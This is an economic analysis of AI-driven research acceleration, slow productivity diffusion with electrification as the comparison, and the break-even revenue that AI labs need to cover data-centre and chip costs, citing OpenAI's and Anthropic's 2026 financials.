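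A large training run now takes three months or more. Labs can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far this can go. Even with a minimum cycle time, gains could be enormous, because a lab could achieve several doublings in one cycle. Ord's result therefore makes an infinite endpoint less plausible but doesn't rule out years of progress in a few months.

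### Feedback through the rest of the economy

A lab's software is only one part of the feedback loop between AI and AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

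An invented example with two sectors, software and hardware, shows why the network matters. Suppose 1% more accumulated progress in either sector increases the flow of new ideas by 0.6% in that sector and by 0.5% in the other. Neither sector could accelerate alone, because its flow of new ideas would grow more slowly than its accumulated progress. But if accumulated progress grows by 1% in both sectors, each flow grows by 1.1%, and both sectors accelerate.

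Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. The result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from today. Ord's point about cycle times also applies here, and the later part of the curve is less credible than the earlier acceleration.

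A financial correction would damage the economic loop most. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version for a single company, in which better models bring in money, the company spends the money on compute, and the compute is used to produce better models. The labs get much of that money from investors who expect future revenue, so spending on compute can outpace sales while investors are confident and fall when they lose confidence.

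### What the labs report

AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic's own models rated the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision at about 1% in early 2026 and 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

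None of these figures measures how much faster research is moving. A lab can produce far more code without making many more discoveries. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet METR's November analysis found that the company's capability scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. OpenAI's increase is even harder to interpret because Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share itself. A 100-fold rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

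Surveys come closer to measuring productivity, but they depend on people's judgement of their own work. In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a controlled METR study in 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has published a comparable trial with the systems the labs use now.

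Anthropic compared the quality of Claude's and human researchers' decisions about what to do next in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Other results are weaker. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Naam also found slower progress on real work at OpenAI.

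CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see AI use inside the labs as an early feedback loop, while others see it as an ordinary tool, like the modern programming languages that replaced machine code. The labs' figures fit both views. Telling them apart would require knowing how much each improvement in the models speeds up research.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that relationship. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and the labs' research effort had both grown about threefold a year, so efficiency doubled each time effort did. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how greater efficiency affects capabilities. Across models, doubling compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

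To keep the next doubling from taking longer, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The two models are 16 points apart. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, the gain was about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The real figure was probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate their own productivity and staff time is only one input to research. The gains in METR's survey would imply 2–4% per point.

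The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on the inputs. Ho estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if the labs' research effort has also been growing much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests, the threshold rises again.

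The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. In a note published by METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their result does not contradict the six-year simulation. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over software research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the AI systems of 2026 can already sustain an acceleration. A lab could be below the threshold today and cross it once its systems can do the tasks that still need people. Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers.

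### Where an acceleration could stall

Progress can speed up for a while, then slow because part of the work is something AI does not improve. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI researchers keep making one of them cheaper. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a speedup a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

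The easiest improvements may run out quickly too. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap to run but reaches only the low branches. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay about their model, estimates that what agents could find in March 2026 was worth about a week of a professional's work on the best existing algorithms. Running the agent again does not add another week's worth, because it has already found the improvements it can reach. If this is right, dividing a lab's token budget by the tokens needed for a day's work greatly overstates how many researchers the lab has gained.

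Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives a similar range for a lab whose human staff already improve efficiency fourfold a year. With ten times as many researchers, the annual improvement might be fortyfold if plenty of good ideas were still untested, but only 4.8-fold if people had already been finding most of the useful ones. The author considers the fortyfold improvement unlikely and doubts that models can yet come up with important new research directions, though they could test a human researcher's ideas on a scale that was previously impossible.

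Compute could limit AI research more than ideas do. Chan and colleagues say limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments might predict the results of large ones well enough to remove that requirement, but the evidence is mixed. If they cannot, AI systems that do research would increase the demand for chips instead of substituting for them, and a cut in spending would slow both these systems and human researchers.

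An acceleration might also stay within a few fields. AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an algorithm works, as they can with much programming and mathematics. In biology, they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Investors could see dramatic gains in narrow capabilities while customers still had little reason to pay more.

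### Forecasts of automated research

Some forecasts for the next few years are about whether AI can do AI research, and others are about whether progress will accelerate.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI system can autonomously build its own successor | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | By June 2026 | A system of many AI agents fully automates research | By 2028 |
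| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI can complete AI research projects that take people months | By mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
| Experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples | 20% chance by 2029 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR | August 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples | 8% chance by 2029 |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The percentages for both groups are medians.

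The most optimistic forecasts come from people whose employers need investors to believe in rapid progress. Lermen (2026), who reports Pachocki's prediction, advises readers to keep this in mind. Clark and Pachocki also co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the first three rows of the table are not fully independent. Their forecasts still deserve some weight because they have inside knowledge. Pachocki also predicted an AI research "intern" by late 2026, and OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built one.

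The mid-2028 date comes from METR's time horizons. If a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach almost nine months of full-time work by mid-2028. But before a lab could leave months of research to AI, the AI would have to be much more than 50% reliable, and the lab would need a way to judge results that have no simple score.

METR's survey asked about the pace of progress, which matters more here than who does the work. Its respondents answered before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code and before the recent rise in capability scores, so the probabilities they gave are likely too low now. But a tripling would be much more than the 1.9-fold acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. AI could automate most of the labs' research by 2028 without tripling the pace of progress.

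## How long a capable technology takes to raise output

A better model raises production only when people use it to make more goods and services, or the same ones with fewer resources. Companies have to find suitable tasks, change the work around them and learn to check the results. Similar changes took decades with electricity. If they take nearly as long with AI, capability could improve quickly for years while total factor productivity barely grew.

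### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on a version of Hulten's theorem. It holds that when part of the economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, productivity in the whole economy rises in proportion to that part's size:

productivity gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

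He started with an estimate that tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of the economy. Research on computer vision suggested that companies could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Early studies of call-centre workers and of people doing writing tasks put the average saving in labour costs at 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

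Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. A draft from April 2024 used a slightly higher labour share, which gave 0.71%. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.55%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

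These inputs describe the AI tools of 2023, so they are a historical baseline rather than a forecast based on today's models. The table shows the results of changing them one at a time and then together.

| Assumption | Share of output affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI saves twice as much | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
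| Companies automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Both | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| AI halves costs in half the economy | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

Better models add little to output in this formula unless they are also more widely used. Even if AI did the affected 4.6% of work at no cost, the gain would be only 4.6% over the decade. Expecting AI to add two percentage points a year to productivity growth means assuming something close to the last row, with companies in half the economy reorganising within ten years.

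### What the higher estimates assume

Marginal Revolution considers a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, ten times the draft's figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches a higher estimate by putting new experimental results into Acemoglu's formula. In its experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. If better models cut the time needed by another 8% a year, people with AI would be 175.1% more productive than those without it by the middle of the decade. Multiplying that increase by the 19.9% of tasks exposed and a labour share of 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

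Two choices explain much of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate. The higher estimate assumes that companies will automate all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them. It also uses the increase in output per hour where the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64% less time for the same task, and with that saving the formula gives a gain of about 7%. The gain would be larger if customers bought much more of what became cheaper, but Hulten's theorem is unreliable for changes of that size.

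*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's calculation is too narrow because it leaves out AI's effect on research and development. By its account, more use of computing in research could double productivity growth. Making a task cheaper raises output once, while faster discovery can raise it every year. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy is relying mainly on faster discovery, so changing Acemoglu's two inputs will not settle the disagreement.

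Automated research might still raise output slowly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both the production of goods and the search for ideas. Growth in the model stays slow for a long time because the tasks left to people improve slowly and nothing else can easily replace them, so the tasks AI cannot do matter more than how well it does the others.

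### Why electricity took 40 years

The standard example of a slow payoff is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David cited it as a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he asked why a wave of inventions, including the computer, had coincided with disappointing productivity growth.

Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to History News Network's account of David's paper. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth then accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David's statistical analysis linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

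A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and placed the machines where the shafts could reach them. Many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, which gained them almost nothing, according to Buteau in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

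The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the heavy shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. But few owners would demolish a steam-powered factory that still made money, so the new layout spread largely as companies built new plants. Engineers and managers also had to learn to design and run them.

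Electricity greatly raised output after a slow start, so a slow start does not rule out a large effect from AI. But other technologies that started slowly never raised output much, so electricity's history does not establish that AI will.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies that adopt a technology with many uses also invest in training, new procedures and better data. National accounts miss most of this investment because it produces nothing that a company sells or lists as an asset.

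Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units a day, and ten of them stop production work to redesign the process around AI. Output falls to 90 units with the same workforce, so statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity. They do not count the new process as output, although the company paid ten salaries to create it. When the ten return to production and output reaches 115, measured productivity is 15% above its starting point. That figure overstates the improvement, because part of the increase is a return on an investment that the statistics never recorded. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

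Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after adjusting for unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software.

Supporters of AI investment can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing statistic, because a wasted reorganisation also lowers productivity at first. The way to tell a useful reorganisation from a wasted one is to check whether output within companies rises as people gain experience.

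### More code, but few more releases

AI raised output at one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

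The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they began using AI with how it changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and most of the gain came as they kept using them.

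The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The extra code doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though reversals would not reveal every defect. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The older repositories resemble David's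 old factories in this respect, although the newer ones also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, grew 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856 a month per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. An AI company's revenue can therefore grow much faster than its customers' output.

A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect through to published releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote 17 times as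 many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work between writing code and publishing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so neither replaces the other well. Suppose a release depends equally on code from AI and on work by people. At that elasticity, doubling the code without adding human work would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

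These results also show that the estimate from Acemoglu's formula depends heavily on whether we measure the time saved per commit or per release. A developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits spends 64% less time on each, which matches the saving implied by *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The time saving per release is 23%, slightly below the 27% that Acemoglu used, which was based on much weaker tools.

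More software does not necessarily mean more use of software, either. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in their total use in the first three months after launch. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves and much of what they sell to other businesses, such as the products of the company He and colleagues studied. Quartz (2026) points out that part of the gap may also be due to a delay, because developers may release code weeks or months after writing it, and autonomous agents only became widely available in mid-2025.

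Studies of older tools found smaller effects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers benefited. The large gains in 2026 suggest that better tools and more practice matter, even though much of the benefit disappears before release.

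### Adoption and profits across companies

Companies outside software are adopting AI steadily, but with fewer visible results than software companies. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change to the survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, AI use would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. The survey counts a firm as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

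In a mid-2025 survey by McKinsey (2025), no more than 10% of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI agents in any single business function. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes was flat at 37%.

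The flat share could mean that companies are still paying for the reorganisation, as the J-curve predicts, or that agents save too little to affect profits. Gains could also have grown at the firms that already reported an effect, which the share would not show because it counts firms rather than money. A company may also lose much of what it saves if its competitors adopt the same tools and cut their prices, in which case output rises but profits do not.

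A study that Fisher (2025) discusses found that AI saved an average of 2.8% of work time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day, and found no effect yet on earnings or hours. A saving that small would barely show in national statistics. Imas had believed that the gains had not reached aggregate data, but he changed his view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to US productivity figures. He cautions that the figures are not final. Even a lasting improvement would be hard to attribute to AI, because many other things affect productivity.

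### The claim that 95% saw no return

Fortune (2025) reported in August that only about 5% of companies' AI pilot programmes were quickly increasing revenue, and that most of the others had little or no measurable effect on profit. The finding came from NANDA, an MIT project that develops technology for AI agents. Its report claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. According to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the story contributed to a sell-off on the Nasdaq.

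Wiblin traces the figure to a chart about custom AI tools, which companies build or buy for a particular task. The chart shows that 60% of organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. If all three percentages refer to the whole sample, 80% of organisations never ran a pilot, and a quarter of the 20% that ran one succeeded. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises the report for never making clear what the 5% is a percentage of.

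The standard for success was also strict. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers assessed the return at six months, according to Marketing AI Institute. So a tool that broke even or took a year to pay off counted as a failure. Staff at over 90% of the companies used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for work, but the researchers gave these little credit because they mainly improved individual productivity.

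*Fortune* reported that the research included 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found only 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report. If the chart refers to the 52 interviews, about ten organisations ran pilots and two or three succeeded. Even if the ten were a random sample, three successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The authors also had an interest in the outcome because they were working on the kind of agent technology the report recommended.

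Failed pilots are common. A second article in Fortune (2025) cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. The NANDA report supports the claim that few of the organisations it studied had profitable custom tools by mid-2025, but it cannot show that AI use in general earned nothing. It also predates the agents that companies began to adopt widely in 2026.

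### Whether AI that can do whole jobs would spread faster

Most of the bottlenecks described above exist because AI does part of a job and people do the rest. In the example of a release that depends equally on code and human work, output would double if AI could double both. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models this possibility by ranking tasks by the computation they require. In the model, machines eventually perform all human work if there is a limit to its complexity, and people stop being the bottleneck. Otherwise, some human tasks always remain.

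An AI system that could do a whole office job would have clear advantages over the electric motor. A company could rent it over the internet and give it the same instructions, files and deadlines as an employee, without first redesigning the work. New companies could organise themselves around such systems from the start. Computing capacity might not limit their use either, at least for office work. If the estimate in the previous section is even roughly right, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, a number equivalent to a substantial part of the US workforce.

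An AI system that can do a job in a test may still not be trusted to do it in practice. Someone has to give the system access to confidential records, notice its mistakes and answer for them. Regulators and customers may insist on a human signature, and work that involves physical objects needs robots as well as models. Even at the company that He and colleagues studied, which had willing managers and unlimited tools, doubling the number of pull requests took ten months, and people were still reviewing most of them at the end.

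AI adoption already appears faster than electrification was. The Census figures are rising by about six percentage points a year, while the electric motor's share of factory power rose by just over two. The comparison is rough because the Census figures count a firm fully even if it uses AI only once a week, while the factory figures measure how much of the work electricity did. AI that could do whole jobs would probably spread in years rather than decades for work that is done on a screen and is easy to check, and more slowly elsewhere.

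Even if customers needed only five years to reorganise, that might be too slow for the investors of 2026. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over six years, so most of the accounting life of the chips bought in 2026 would be over before the full gains arrived.

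## The revenue the spending needs

A data centre has to earn back its cost before its chips lose their value. Whether it does so depends on what the site costs to build and run, what return investors require, and how long the chips generate revenue.

### The break-even calculation

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft for the Brookings Institution, estimates that an AI data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. Suppose its owner pays a cost K today and then receives the same amount, A, at the end of each of n years. If investors require a return of r, a payment that arrives in t years is worth A ÷ (1 + r)^t today. Setting the sum of those values equal to K gives the annual capital charge:

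A = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With a 10% return and a useful life of three years, the charge is $16.5 billion a year. In the first year, $4.1 billion of that is the return on the original $41 billion, and the other $12.4 billion pays back part of the cost. The return shrinks as the unpaid balance falls, and the third payment clears the balance. The annual charge would be $10.8 billion with a useful life of five years and $6.7 billion with ten.

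Buildings last much longer than chips, however. In a March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh priced a 200-megawatt site at $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Scaled to one gigawatt, that comes to $28 billion for equipment and $13 billion for the building and power infrastructure. If those last 20 years, they add $1.5 billion a year.

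Running the site costs much less than building it. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt used all year costs $0.7 billion. Staff, repairs and insurance, assumed to cost another $0.5 billion, would bring the total to $1.2 billion a year.

| Useful life of the chips | Capital charge if the whole site lasts only as long as the chips | Capital charge for the chips alone | Total with 20-year buildings, power and staff |
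|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $16.5 billion | $11.3 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Five years | $10.8 billion | $7.4 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Ten years | $6.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion |

The $41 billion estimate agrees fairly well with other figures. Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions for Goldman Sachs imply about $44 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million per megawatt for the building is within the $8 million to $14 million that Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* gives for the shell alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* treats electricity as negligible next to construction and hardware, which also fits the table.

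At Lee and Greenbaum's figure of 3 kilowatts per accelerator, a gigawatt can power about 333,000 accelerators. If each one lasts five years and is rented constantly, it has to earn about $3.50 an hour. If customers rent it only 80% of the time, it has to earn $4.30 per rented hour. With a three-year life and no idle time, it has to earn $4.80 an hour.

Investors' required return matters less than the life of the chips. Raising the return from 10% to 15% increases the five-year total from $10.1 billion to $11.6 billion, while shortening the life to three years increases it to $14.0 billion.

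Delays also use up part of a chip's life. According to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that the company might have chips it could not plug in. If $28 billion of chips with a five-year life wait a year for power, they must earn $9.7 billion a year over the remaining four years, instead of $7.4 billion a year over five.

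### How long the chips keep earning

The best-known criticism of the companies' accounts came in November 2025 from Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that the companies spread the cost of chips over too many years, even though Nvidia replaces its products every two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation, the part of an asset's cost charged to each year, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

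Other critics also assume that chips have short lives. The Business Times article gives two to five years, and an article on interest.co.nz says chips are effectively unusable after three to five. ChinaTalk uses three years in its cost comparison. Alphabet, by contrast, assumes six years for its servers.

The $28 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt site depreciates by $4.7 billion a year if the owner assumes it will last six years, and by $9.3 billion a year if the owner assumes three. An owner that assumes six years therefore reports $4.7 billion more profit in each of the first three years, although it paid the same amount for the equipment. If the equipment stops earning money after three years, the owner has to write off the remaining $14 billion at once.

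Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100, released in 2020, was still in heavy use. CoreWeave said the same month that a customer had renewed a contract for H100 chips, released in 2022, at a price within 5% of the original. The cloud companies disagreed about the right period. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers to five and a half.

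Open-market rental prices were less reassuring than CoreWeave's renewal. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023, when chips were very scarce, but often for $2 to $3 by 2025. An old chip can therefore be fully booked and still earn far less than it did when new.

Suppose the rent for a set of chips falls by 20% a year. To recover $28 billion over five years at a 10% return, the chips would have to earn $10.5 billion in the first year, compared with $7.4 billion if rents stayed level. In the fifth year they would earn only $4.3 billion. Even if the chips lasted the six years that Alphabet assumes, their remaining rents after three years would be worth about $10.4 billion, while their book value would still be $14 billion.

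CoreWeave's experience is also an imperfect test of demand for older chips, because Nvidia supports the value of its own hardware. Chicago Booth describes a $6.3 billion agreement from September 2025 under which Nvidia will buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until early 2032. Five years is a reasonable central assumption for the calculations below, but it would be optimistic to assume that rents stay level for all five.

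### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's listing documents and OpenAI's reports to investors give the clearest view yet of what customers pay for frontier models. The table takes Anthropic's revenue and run rate from its filing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly results come from documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal*, as reported in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

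| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Run rate | About $50 billion, end of September | $81 billion, end of October |
| Computing commitments | About $750 billion | $901 billion |

OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. That figure is adjusted to leave out some costs, while Anthropic's $0.6 billion loss is unadjusted. On its own adjusted measure, Anthropic had a profit margin of 11%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

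Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the $50 billion run rate reported for OpenAI in October was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. *The Wall Street Journal* also put the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November. If both $50 billion figures are right, the run rate barely grew in two months, though rounding could hide several billion dollars of growth.

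Anthropic's run rate is well above its recent annual revenue because the company has grown quickly. Its revenue was about $35 billion in the 12 months to September. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and its run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October.

Anthropic's net loss makes its operations look much worse than they are. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had raised money with notes that investors can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains that the notes become more valuable when the company does, and that accounting rules require it to record the increase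 as a loss.

A better guide to Anthropic's business is its revenue per dollar spent on compute. In 2025 it earned $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That is 63 cents of revenue per dollar spent. The brokerage Ashika Institutional Equities puts the figure at $2.08 for the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 for the third, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026).

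Ashika estimates that Anthropic will break even at $1.20 to $1.25. Anthropic made a small operating loss at $1.72 because it also pays for staff, sales and other expenses. In the third quarter, it needed about $1.78 to break even. Ashika's estimate can be right only if those other costs grow much more slowly than compute.

### What the labs have promised to pay

The size of Anthropic's commitments is hard to interpret without knowing the period they cover. The Korea Times reported in September that the company planned to spend $518 billion in the coming year, while Observer gives the same figure as the total for a decade. The November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and some payments due as late as 2045.

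Ashika counts about $452 billion due before the end of 2030. The first year accounts for $70.7 billion, and the rest averages $117 billion a year. At $1.25 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $147 billion of annual revenue, 1.8 times its October run rate. With its third-quarter mix of costs, it would need $209 billion, or 2.6 times that rate. These targets are demanding but plausible for a company whose revenue rose 47% in one quarter.

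The filing's total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic would probably have to sign more contracts to keep growing.

The greater danger is that Anthropic's revenue could fall while its costs stay fixed. It has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", in the words of the filing quoted by thezvi. But many of its largest customers can cut their spending or leave, and two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

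Anthropic can absorb a shortfall for some time. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since sold more shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer were new, so most of the proceeds go to the company. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue does not yet cover its current costs, and its commitments include a contract with Oracle worth around $300 billion.

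### Counting each dollar once

A lab's payments for compute are also a cloud provider's revenue, so adding the lab's revenue to the provider's overstates what customers pay. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, as much as OpenAI earned from all its own customers, so OpenAI needed other funding for the rest of its expenses.

Microsoft and Amazon, the only hyperscalers that disclose their AI revenue, report a combined run rate of $60 billion to $70 billion, according to The Business Times. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, at about $40 billion a year, probably make up more than half of that. This leaves at most $20 billion to $30 billion from other customers, including some from Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from both companies.

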